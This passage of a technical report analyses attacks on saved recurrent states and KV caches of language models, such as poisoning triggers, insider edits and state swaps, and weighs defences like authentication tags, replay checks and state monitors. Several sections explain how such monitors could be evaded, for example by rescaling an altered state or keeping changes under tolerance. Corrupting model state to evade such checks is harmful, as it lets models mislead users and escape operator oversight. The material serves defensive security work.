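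The proof also assumes that the input can change smoothly, and it relies on small steps to reach a text that has a low radius and normal-looking output. But real inputs are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. There may be no token sequence near the point the search approaches, and the best nearby sequence might not meet both conditions.

Suppose that the probability of any set of outputs after an attack text is within τ of its probability after some ordinary text. If an output-based detector flags the ordinary text with probability f, it flags the attack with probability at most f + τ. For example, if the false-alarm rate f is 1% and τ is 2%, the detector catches the attack at most 3% of the time. This limit applies to every output-based detector, but only for attacks that produce such similar outputs. Experiments are needed to determine whether such attacks exist.

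Bonetto's comparison with simple output filters doesn't settle whether monitoring can detect a poisoned state. One filter, based on the probability a language model assigns to the text, reportedly caught 31% of attacks with false alarms on 2% of ordinary prompts. If the test had equal numbers of attacks and ordinary prompts, 94% of the filter's alarms would be correct, but Bonetto lists 42%.

A model's output can look normal even when its state is poisoned. If the model has lost an account number from page 1, its answers to questions about page 5 need not change. When someone asks for the number, the answer does change, but a wrong number looks as plausible as the right one, so an output monitor would have to know the correct answer to catch the error.

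An operator could test the state by planting a known fact early in the context and asking for it later. This would probably catch an attack that erased most of the state, but it would be much weaker against a selective change. A test with m different queries checks at most m of the 128 directions in a typical head. An attacker could add information in the remaining directions, like the dormant associations discussed earlier, without changing any test result.

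Testers could use longer texts, since every token produces a query in every head, but 128 tokens cover all the directions only if none of their queries is a linear combination of the others. Testers would also have to compare each head's output with clean values, because a small error in one head may not change the final answer.

### What the two detectors would miss in a saved state

CLASP takes only text as input, so like any text filter, it would give the same result before and after someone altered a saved state. Applying the method to the protected model's own activations might work better, but that would need a new classifier trained on examples of altered states, which nobody has published.

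SpectralGuard runs inside the protected model, but each layer computes its transition factors from its current input, not from its state. In Mamba's first layer, this input comes only from the tokens, so the factors would be the same for a clean state and any altered one, except that a changed convolution buffer could affect them for the first few tokens. Bonetto's single-layer version measures only this layer, so it would not detect an altered state.

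In higher layers, an altered state can affect the transition factors indirectly, through the layers below. But SpectralGuard checks for unusual forgetting, which an attack on a stored state doesn't need to cause. If someone replaces a saved state with zeros, the memory is gone before the model reads another token, and every later transition factor may be normal. A state prepared to make the model answer in French would probably shift the factors too, though perhaps no more than a French document would.

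Neither paper includes a test with an altered state. These predictions follow from how the detectors work.

### Checking the numbers in the state

A monitor could instead examine the state when a server loads it. The simplest check measures the norm of each layer's or head's state and flags any norm outside the usual range. This would catch a state full of zeros or one with very large values.

However, the usual range is hard to define. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) shows that the norm of a Mamba state can explode or vanish as the input grows, so a normal value after 500 tokens may be abnormal after 50,000. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) reports that the mean and variance of some heads in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model changed sharply once the input exceeded the training length, even though the input was only line breaks and involved no attack. A check with fixed limits could therefore raise a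 false alarm on any long document.

A large norm isn't necessarily a sign of damage either. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) reports that a training method that helps Mamba-2 cope with long texts also leads to higher norms at almost every position.

A norm monitor would also miss small changes. In a 128-by-128 head, random noise with 1% of the state's norm typically changes that norm by only about 0.01%. An attacker who knew about the check could rescale the altered state to its original norm. The only published test of a norm monitor against attacks is one of Bonetto's baselines. The monitor caught 51% of text attacks with a 5% false-alarm rate, but the listed precision of 62% is inconsistent with those figures.

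Simple cosine similarity barely distinguishes the states left by unrelated sentences, even though comparing directions seems more promising than comparing sizes. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) took the final states of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model after different sentences and averaged the state numbers within each channel. The average cosine similarity between sentences was 0.9999, an angle of 0.8 degrees, even for subjects as different as cats and quantum mechanics. If an attacker swapped in the state from an unrelated sentence, a check that required a similarity of 0.99 would accept it.

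The differences between states may still be informative once the part they share is removed. Suppose normal states have an average of (100, 0), and the second number has a standard deviation of 1. An altered state of (100, 8) has a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the average, but its second number is eight standard deviations from the average. A check that subtracts the average and scales each direction by its normal variation would detect the change.

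Full-sized states make that check harder to build. One 128-by-128 head has 16,384 numbers, and describing how they vary together takes about 134 million values. A practical version would have to ignore most of these relationships. It would also accept any state produced by an ordinary document, because such states count as normal. These include a state copied from another customer's conversation, and perhaps one left by a hidden instruction.

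A third approach is to find out what the state contains. Wagh and Singh trained small classifiers, or probes, on the averaged states. On a test of whether sentences were grammatical, the probe gave the same answer for all 1,043 examples, which they attribute to the near-identical directions. However, another probe classified film reviews as positive or negative with 79.0% accuracy, so the averaged states hold some usable content.

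In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025; not the team that corrupted KV caches) went further and tried to recover the text itself. They started a second Mamba model from the saved recurrent state and convolution buffer, and trained it to reproduce the original text. With 130-million-parameter models, the overlap between the original and the reconstruction was 98.6% for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0% for 128 tokens and 66.6% for 256 tokens.

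An operator could use a decoder like this as a monitor by comparing its reconstruction with the conversation log. This would probably reveal a state that came from a completely different short text, but a single altered detail would be much harder to find. At 256 tokens, the reconstructions left out 50.8% of numbers and 35.8% of organisation names, or 22.7% and 12.3% with 1.4-billion-parameter models. If the reconstruction gave the wrong payment amount, the operator couldn't tell whether someone had changed the state, the model had failed to retain the amount, or the decoder had made an error.

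The decoder also learned only from states produced by real text, so it might turn a state with an added steering vector into fluent text that shows no trace of the vector. Hossain and colleagues didn't test altered states or texts longer than 256 tokens. Training the decoder for the 1.4-billion-parameter model took several weeks on one GPU.

If the tokens were logged, running them through the model again gives a far more exact comparison than a decoder could. A decoder would be more useful when the log is missing, but then the operator has nothing to compare the decoder's reconstruction with.

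## Which integrity checks would protect a saved state?

A server can detect changes to a saved recurrent state without interpreting its contents. When it saves the state, it computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that depends on a secret key and every bit of the data. When it loads the state, it recomputes the tag and compares the two. Someone without the key can change the state but has practically no chance of producing a matching tag. A digital signature works similarly but uses a private key for signing and a public key for checking, so people who can check a signature can't forge one.

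Either method shows that the bytes haven't changed since the key holder tagged them, but not that the text that produced them was harmless. If a model reads a HiSPA trigger and the server then saves the damaged state, the server tags that state like any other, and every later check succeeds.

The same gap appears when an attacker controls the program that holds the key. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents pass KV caches to one another, with a MAC over a list that names the sender, session and model and includes a hash of the cache. In self-tests, the check accepted the original cache and rejected both a cache with a single changed value and one from the wrong session. The method could not detect a harmful cache that a compromised sender had tagged itself. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) summarises results for a MAC of this kind, which accepted all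 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones.

Beheshti and Xu's method hides a keyed pattern in the numbers of a KV cache instead of placing a tag beside them. The pattern survives because later agents only add entries to the cache. A pattern hidden in a recurrent state would presumably fade with the rest of the content.

### What the tag has to cover

If an integrity tag covers only the state's numbers, an attacker can still use a genuine state in the wrong place. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) describes a design for assistants that keep saved model states as long-term memory. It lists the conditions under which restoring a saved session is equivalent to reading it again, including the same model weights, the same complete token prefix and continued position numbers. A protected record should cover each of these conditions, as well as who may use the state and when.

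| Field under the tag | What it stops |
|---|---|
| Recurrent state, convolution buffers and, in a hybrid, the KV cache | Editing any number, or pairing one conversation's recurrent state with another's KV cache |
| Hash of the model weights, and tokenizer version | Loading the state into a model that gives its numbers a different meaning |
| Numeric precision and layout | Making the program decode the same bytes as different numbers |
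| Hash of every token read so far | Attaching the state to a text that didn't produce it |
| Owner | Loading one customer's state for another |
| Position | Resuming at the wrong token |
| Counter | Restoring an earlier save of the same conversation |
| Expiry time | Using a genuine state long after the operator meant to retire it |

The server joins these fields in a fixed order and computes one tag over all of them. The token hash already implies the position, but a separate position field lets the server reject some mismatches before hashing a long text. Kfir and Kfir point out that two systems with the same precision label can still update a state differently.

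### Why a valid tag doesn't stop a swap

Suppose a customer tells an assistant on Monday which account to pay an invoice to, then corrects the account number on Tuesday. The server saves and tags the state on both days. An intruder who can write to the storage then copies Monday's file over Tuesday's. The tag is still valid because the server wrote those bytes, so the model continues with the wrong account.

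The extra fields help only if the server compares them with information from outside the saved record. It should take the owner from the login and the tokens from its own conversation log. If it reads the expected owner from the saved record, the ownership check will always pass, even when the record belongs to another customer.

In the invoice example, the token hash exposes the swap because Monday's state doesn't match Tuesday's log. If the intruder also restores Monday's log, the hash matches again. The server can then detect the swap only if it counts saves and stores the count where the intruder can't write. If the count were in the saved record, the intruder would restore the old count along with everything else.

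*Opal* (2026), a design for private AI memory, treats freshness and integrity as separate guarantees and keeps a separate rollback record. It still allows recovery to return to the latest authenticated checkpoint, so some recent changes can be lost by design.

Checkpoints of shared openings are simpler to protect. They need no counter, because a checkpoint made last week is as correct as one made today if the model and tokens are the same. The token hash and model hash provide most of the protection.

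*Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (2025) demonstrates an attack that replaces blocks of a conversation's KV cache with foreign content and can steer the conversation towards a topic the attacker chose. If a server's integrity tag for each block didn't cover the block's owner or position, the swapped blocks would pass the check.

The most complete tested scheme of this kind is VEILKV, from *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It encrypts and authenticates stored KV caches, and it binds each private part to its owner, a number used only once and a key version. Yi and colleagues altered the metadata, changed encrypted bytes and cut files short. In all 493,640 checks, the system rejected the invalid input before it reached the model. It also rejected reused numbers, even after a restart. They say a production system would still need hardware protection for the keys and a guard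 against rollback of the list of key versions. They didn't test recurrent states.

### What tagging costs

A 32-byte tag adds about one part in 800,000 to a 24 MiB state, so storage isn't a concern. Hashing that state takes about 25 milliseconds at 1 GB/s and about 5 milliseconds at 5 GB/s. Kimi K3's 207 MiB state would take about 217 milliseconds at 1 GB/s.

Measurements on KV caches give some idea of how much an integrity check would slow generation. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* describes a check that hashes a cached block when vLLM first stores it and again whenever a request reuses it. The check caught all 120 injected bit flips. Generation ran at 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference within the noise.

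That doesn't show that hashing takes no time. The six shared blocks held 13.5 MiB, about half the size of the example state. At the measured speed, a 128-token answer takes around 9 seconds, so a 0.5% variation is nearly 50 milliseconds, which could easily hide a short hashing step. The test machine's processor and GPU also shared memory. With a separate graphics card, the system would have to copy the data across before hashing it.

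VEILKV was slower, partly because it also encrypts the data and moves it between the GPU and the CPU. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, protecting a cache took 103 to 555 milliseconds and recovering it took 37 to 494, depending on the length of the text. A 24 MiB state is the same size as that model's 32-bit cache for 96 tokens. Interpolating from the published times suggests that a state of this size would take about 140 milliseconds to protect and 75 to recover.

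KV-Cloak, a lighter alternative, scrambles the cache on the GPU in 32 to 33 milliseconds to hide its contents. However, Yi and colleagues recovered every token in each full block they tested, but not always in the right order. Unlike a tag, such scrambling also doesn't prove where the cache came from.

The bit-flip check uses an unkeyed hash, which is enough against faults in GPU memory when the hash is stored elsewhere. An insider who can write to both the state and the hash could alter the state and compute a new hash, so a saved state needs a message authentication code (MAC) whose key the storage system doesn't hold. The check also leaves a short gap between verifying a block and using it. A server could narrow this gap by copying a checkpoint into private memory and verifying the copy before using it. The vLLM maintainers declined the proposed patch because they did not consider the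 threat plausible in current deployments.

### Recomputing the state from its text

A replay check, which needs no tag, recomputes a state from its logged tokens and compares the result with the stored copy. The weights, the starting state and the tokens determine the state up to rounding, so a large difference means something went wrong.

Ramesh (2026), in *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*, provides the best evidence that replaying text from a checkpoint works for recurrent layers. In experiments on Kimi Linear, the predecessor of Kimi K3, Ramesh removed one statement from each conversation by returning to an earlier checkpoint and replaying the remaining text. In all 80 conversations, the resulting recurrent states, convolution buffers, attention caches and next-token scores exactly matched those of a model that had never read the statement. Both runs used the same software and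 arithmetic, which is the easiest case for an exact match.

Replay detects altered numbers and swapped states as long as the log is genuine, so the log needs its own tag. Replay doesn't detect a state that a trigger damaged, because the trigger is in the log and damages the recomputed state too, so text screening is still needed as a separate check.

The main drawback of replay is the time it takes. A system that processes 10,000 tokens per second needs 10 seconds to replay a conversation of 100,000 tokens, about 400 times as long as hashing a 24 MiB state at one gigabyte per second. Replaying the whole conversation at every load would remove the reason for saving states. Replaying from a trusted checkpoint is faster because the system processes only the later text.

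### How much difference to allow

Two untampered runs can give slightly different numbers because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. GPUs add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware, the software kernel (the routine that does the calculation) and how many requests they process together. The numbers can also differ if a recurrent model builds a state token by token while writing an answer and the replay processes the same tokens in parallel chunks.

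*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one engine ran the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose the most probable token. Kernels that give the same result for any batch size remove much of this variation on fixed hardware.

For recurrent states, the size of the difference varies greatly between implementations. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports that a fast Mamba kernel agreed with a plain step-by-step calculation to about 0.0000016. For Mamba-3, with 16-bit inputs and outputs, the gap was 0.002 to 0.004, so no single tolerance would suit both.

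Karvonen and colleagues set their threshold by running the model honestly on trusted machines and measuring how far the results differ from a reference. They flag only differences outside that range. Accepting more kinds of hardware widens the range and makes small changes harder to detect. In one test, they used compact fingerprints of the layer activations to try to detect a KV cache that a provider had secretly rounded to 8 bits. Near-perfect detection took 0.375 bytes of fingerprint per token when both sides used the same type of GPU, and 80 times as much, 30 bytes, when the types differed.

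An operator could calibrate a replay check in the same way, by replaying many untouched states and using the recorded differences to set a tolerance for each head. An attacker can still make any change smaller than the tolerance without failing the check.

Suppose a head stores 100 values of size 1 under perpendicular keys, which gives its state a norm of 10. A tolerance of 0.4% of that norm allows a change of size 0.04. If the attacker puts the whole change under one key, the value stored there shifts by 4%, which would probably do little harm.

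The same tolerance is much weaker when the server compares the whole state at once. With 768 such heads, as in the 24-layer example, the total norm is about 277 and the permitted change is 1.1. An attacker could concentrate all of that change in a single head and delete one stored value entirely, so the server should compare each head separately. It should also replay at the precision the model originally used. Kozyrev and Maiboroda's 4-bit model had states about 12.6% away from the 16-bit version, and a tolerance that wide would allow the same deletion even when each head is compared separately.

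Existing tools for verifying a provider's computation, such as *TOPLOC* and DiFR, don't cover recurrent states. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores the 128 largest activations of the last layer in 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. In tests, it identified every change of model, prompt or precision. Both tools were tested only on attention models, and they compare activations or output tokens instead of saved states.

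Either tool might detect an altered state once it affected later tokens, but could miss a dormant association until its cue appeared. Applying TOPLOC's method directly to a state would leave most of it unchecked, since a 24 MiB state holds about 12.6 million numbers. DiFR's fingerprints look more suitable because they are random mixtures of all the numbers. The operator would have to keep the mixture secret, because an attacker who knew it could change the state without changing the fingerprint.

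### Checking only some of the loads

A server can replay a random sample of loads instead of all of them. If it replays a fraction p, the chance of catching at least one of n tampered loads is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

| Tampered loads | 1% replayed | 5% replayed | 20% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% |
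| 200 | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Spot checks work best for a popular shared checkpoint, where one altered state affects many requests. If the server replays 5% of loads, an average of 19 tampered loads still pass before the first detection, and an attacker who targets one customer once has a 95% chance of escaping detection. These figures assume that the attacker can't predict which loads the server will replay and that each replay detects the change.

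False alarms are less of a problem here than for the text detectors. If a server replays 50,000 loads a day and harmless rounding differences exceed the tolerance in 1% of them, there will be 500 false alarms a day. But each replay has already produced a fresh state, so the server can use that one and continue. The false alarms create extra work only for the staff who investigate them.

### Trained starting states have no text to replay

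The publisher of a trained RWKV state could release the training data and code, but repeating the training takes far more compute than a replay, and small rounding differences could build up over thousands of updates, so the result might not match the published file. In practice, a user has to judge the file by who made it and how the model behaves with it.

A signature can establish the first of these. The Open Source Security Foundation has a project for signing machine-learning models of any format and size, using ordinary key pairs, certificates or the Sigstore signing service. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced its first full version in April 2025. Because the project supports any format, it should also work for a state file, although a state needs a signed statement of its exact base model as well. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the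 AI security industry coalition CoSAI, addresses the related problem of keeping tamper-proof records about models.

A signature lets a user detect a file that someone altered after publication, but a dishonest publisher can sign a poisoned state too. Files in Python's pickle format, which is common in PyTorch, can also run hidden code when a program opens them. The safetensors format prevents this because it holds only numbers and a description of them, but those numbers can still be harmful to the model.

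Behavioural testing has to cover what the other checks miss. A user can run the same prompts with and without the trained state and look for differences that the state's description doesn't explain. The test should include the first few hundred tokens, where a starting state has the most influence. It may still miss a change that appears only after a particular cue.

### Keeping customers apart

Operators can also prevent customers from sharing saved states. vLLM's *prefix caching* documentation describes a cache salt, an optional value in a request that the engine mixes into the hash of the first block. Each later block's hash depends on the one before it, so requests with different salts never share any part of the cache. According to Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells private AI services, OpenAI and Anthropic separate prompt caches by organisation or workspace.

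If 100 customers use the same 5,000-token opening and each has a separate checkpoint, the server has to process the opening 100 times instead of once, and the checkpoints, at 24 MiB each, take up about 2.3 GiB. VEILKV avoids some of this duplication by storing a public opening once and protecting each customer's private continuation separately.

A salt changes the label under which the server finds a state but doesn't protect the state's values, so it offers no defense against an insider who can write to the storage. Tinfoil similarly notes that ordinary cache isolation assumes a trustworthy operator. Separate stores with separate keys give more protection, because a stolen key or software defect in one store doesn't expose the others, but they require more memory and administration.

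### Rebuilding from text and resetting

When a check fails, the safest response is to discard the state and rebuild it from the log. In Kfir and Kfir's design, text is the permanent record and the saved state is a disposable copy that saves time. By their figures, a user who produces 30,000 tokens a day generates about 49 MB of text in a year. The attention cache of a Kimi-style hybrid would take about 89 GB for the same text, plus a fixed-size recurrent state for each session. They haven't built the system, but the comparison shows how little storage the text needs.

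Discarding suspicious data can restore much of a system's performance. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, dropping harmful caches raised an answer-quality score from between 0.000 and 0.124 to 0.476 under four kinds of attack. That system could still use other agents' contributions, whereas a single conversation would have to wait for its state to be rebuilt.

Rebuilding a saved state from its log doesn't help if the log still contains the harmful text. Ramesh compared several ways of removing a statement from a model's memory. After being told to forget the statement, the model still gave the answer in 33 of 40 conversations. Hiding the statement's entries in the attention cache prevented direct answers in all 40, but someone who already suspected the answer could still detect traces of it in the model's probabilities.

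Subtracting the statement's original effect on the state is also unreliable, because the statement changes how the model processes later messages. In Ramesh's example, a one-number memory holds 2 with the statement and 1 without it. Later text adds 1 to the first memory and nothing to the second, so they end at 3 and 1. Subtracting the original difference of 1 from 3 gives 2 instead of the correct value, 1.

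Restoring a checkpoint from before the statement and replaying the other messages gave the correct state every time. An operator could remove a discovered trigger the same way. However, Ramesh kept the assistant's later replies as recorded, so any reply that the removed text had influenced would remain in the conversation.

An operator can also have the server save a checkpoint before a model reads an untrusted document. After the model reads the document and writes a short summary, the server restores the checkpoint and gives the model only the summary. If the document contained a trigger, restoring the checkpoint discards the damaged state. In a hybrid model, the server must also return the KV cache to the same point.

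For a 20,000-token document and a 300-token summary, this design requires storing one checkpoint and reading 300 extra tokens. Its main drawback is that the model loses every detail missing from the summary. The summary could also carry over an injected instruction. It could also be poor if the trigger erased the request for it, so the request should come after the document. The design is inferred from how checkpoints work and needs testing.

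### Which defence stops which attack

The table shows how these checks apply to the attackers from the threat model. "Software defect" means a fault that gives one customer a state computed from another prompt.

| Defence | Trigger in a document | Software defect | Poisoned published state | Insider edits numbers | Insider swaps in an old or foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC over the numbers only | No | No | No | Yes | No |
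| MAC over the full record, with a protected counter | No | Yes, if the server compares the token hash | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publisher's signature | No | No | Only if someone else altered the file | For the signed file only | Only if the server requires a particular file |
| Replay check with a protected log | No | Yes | No | Yes, above the tolerance | Yes |
| Cache salts or separate stores | No | Often | No | No | No |
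| Text screening (CLASP, SpectralGuard) | Often for known types | No | No | No | No |
| Rebuilding from a protected log | Only after removing the trigger | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Resetting after untrusted input | Limits the damage | No | No | No | No |
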